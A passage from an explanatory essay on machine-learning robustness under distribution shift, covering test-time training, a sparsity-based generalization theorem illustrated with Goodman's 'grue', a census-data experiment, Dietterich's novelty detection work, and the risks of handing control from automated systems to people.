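Another approach changes the network's weights during use. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision* (2020), Yu Sun, Xiaolong Wang and colleagues also trained an image classifier to recognise how far an image had been rotated. When a new image arrives, the system rotates it by a known amount, adjusts the network slightly to predict that rotation better, then classifies the image. This helped with images corrupted by effects such as fog or noise, but rotating a photograph of a mushroom provides no information about whether the mushroom is poisonous.

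Learning during a task requires feedback before the damage is done. A player can lose a game and try again, but someone who learns about a mushroom by eating it may not get a second attempt, and a driving system can't safely find out how deep a flood is by driving into it. The case for this approach would be weaker if systems that adapt quickly in games remained no better than fixed ones at tasks where early mistakes do serious harm.

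### When a simple rule carries over

Some rules extend far beyond the data they came from. For example, the equations in physics-based weather models still apply on a day hotter than any on record. But any finite dataset also fits endless other rules that agree with the right one so far and diverge later. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1946 with the invented word "grue". In one version, something is grue if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green.

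In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prefer rules that use fewer features. For example, they prefer "emeralds are green", which depends only on what the object is, to "emeralds are grue", which also depends on the date. They call a rule k-sparse if it uses at most k of the n available features, and they prove conditions under which such rules generalize to a new distribution.

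Suppose the true rule is k-sparse and there are at least

m = C · [ (d + k · log n) / ε ] · log( 1/(δε) )

training examples. Here C is a constant, and d measures how flexible the rules on k features are. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule that fits all the training examples has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. It also has an error of at most ε on any new distribution in which the features used by either the learned rule or the true rule occur together as often as before. All the other features can change completely.

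The proof is short. The learned rule is wrong exactly when it disagrees with the true one. Neither rule uses the other features, so changes in those features can't affect how often the two disagree. The term k · log n also grows slowly with the number of features, only doubling when that number goes from 1,000 to a million.

The sparsity theorem covers cases that Ben-David and colleagues' bound could not. If every training photograph of a cat or dog has a red pixel in the top left corner and every new one has a yellow pixel there, a classifier can tell old from new, so the bound's measure of divergence can be at its maximum. The pixel doesn't affect the sparsity theorem as long as neither rule uses it. Another version of the theorem only requires the relevant features to overlap between training and use. If situations that matter are at most ten times as common in use as in training, about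 ten times as many examples are enough, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The theorem does not apply when the learned rule uses a feature whose values have changed since training. Suppose the right answer is always x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule "x₁ if x₂ is 0, otherwise the opposite of x₁" makes no training errors. If x₂ is always 1 in use, the rule is wrong every time, even though it is sparse, with only two features.

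A developer can check which features the learned rule uses but usually doesn't know which ones the true rule uses, so it is hard to confirm that the theorem applies. The theorem also gives no guarantee when a relevant feature takes values that never occurred in training, as with a cyclone stronger than any in the dataset, though a simple rule might still be right there.

The choice of features matters too. Goodman imagined people who treat grue as a basic colour and describe green as "grue until 2030 and then bleen", where bleen is the reverse of grue. For them, the grue rule is the sparse one. Aaronson and colleagues extend their result to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of features, so it no longer depends on some arbitrary choices of coordinates. But we still have to assume that the world's features are more like green than like grue.

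An example with census data illustrates the idea. Models were trained on data from Californians to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested on Texans. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns each model used. The table gives average accuracy, weighting the two income groups equally.

| Columns used | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
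| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

A developer with only Californian data could not have distinguished the last three models, yet one of them was almost ten points worse in Texas. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because Aaronson and colleagues compared the columns one at a time and did not know the true rule. Some of the loss may come from how they prepared the data. Columns for categories found only in California were zero for every Texan, which would hurt a model that relied on them. If denser models regularly did better than sparse ones after a shift, sparsity would be a poor guide to which rules carry over, although the theorem would still be true.

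### Recognising the unfamiliar

Dietterich distinguishes what a task requires, what a system can represent, what its designers know about, and everything that could happen. Designers can add safety margins for the hazards they know about. For other hazards, he wants systems that notice when something is new, and organisations that can diagnose the problem and change the design. His approach does not require a system to get every new situation right.

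*Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar cycle for classifiers, which should reject unknown inputs, group them into new categories and then learn those categories. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) says the field still lacks a unified theory.

Dietterich learned how much the first step matters from a project to monitor the health of streams by counting insects. His group trained a classifier on about 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds, and it was about 90% accurate. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and samples also contain leaves and rubbish. The group estimated that, at the setting that best balanced the two types of error, the system would reject 20% of the familiar insects and accept 20% of everything else. If half of 1,000 items were familiar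 insects, it would count 400 of them and 100 other items, so a fifth of the count would be wrong. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable unless this problem was solved.

Detectors have improved since, but their AUROCs in the comparisons he cites are still only 0.73 to 0.91. He thinks they mostly respond to the absence of familiar features, so an elephant with wings would still pass as an elephant.

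Near misses can reveal hazards that such detectors overlook, but only if someone recognises them as near misses. Suppose a car has to stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car's records show that it kept its distance. To learn from this, the system has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

### When stopping is dangerous

Lehman and colleagues object that recognising something new is not enough for a system to respond well. Stopping is a good response when a delay does little harm, as when an expert can identify an unfamiliar insect the next day. But a car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so a passenger who needs that long to look up and understand the problem may act too late, and stopping in the lane creates another hazard.

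An aircraft can't stop in flight. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot detected a problem and disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable instruments. They stalled the aircraft and did not understand the situation in time to recover. All 228 people on board died.

A safe handover from an automated system to a person requires that the person have the time, information and practice to take over. There must also be enough such people if many systems need help at once. As automation improves, people take over less often and so get less practice. Designers can reduce the need for sudden handovers by building in precautions, such as slowing down early, keeping more distance or carrying spare fuel. These precautions help with many kinds of surprises, but they make the system less efficient even when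 nothing goes wrong.

Dietterich's programme would be less useful if most serious failures happened in situations that systems correctly recognised. Some of Waymo's failures did, including those involving school buses and the flood in San Antonio, so better novelty detection would probably not have prevented them.
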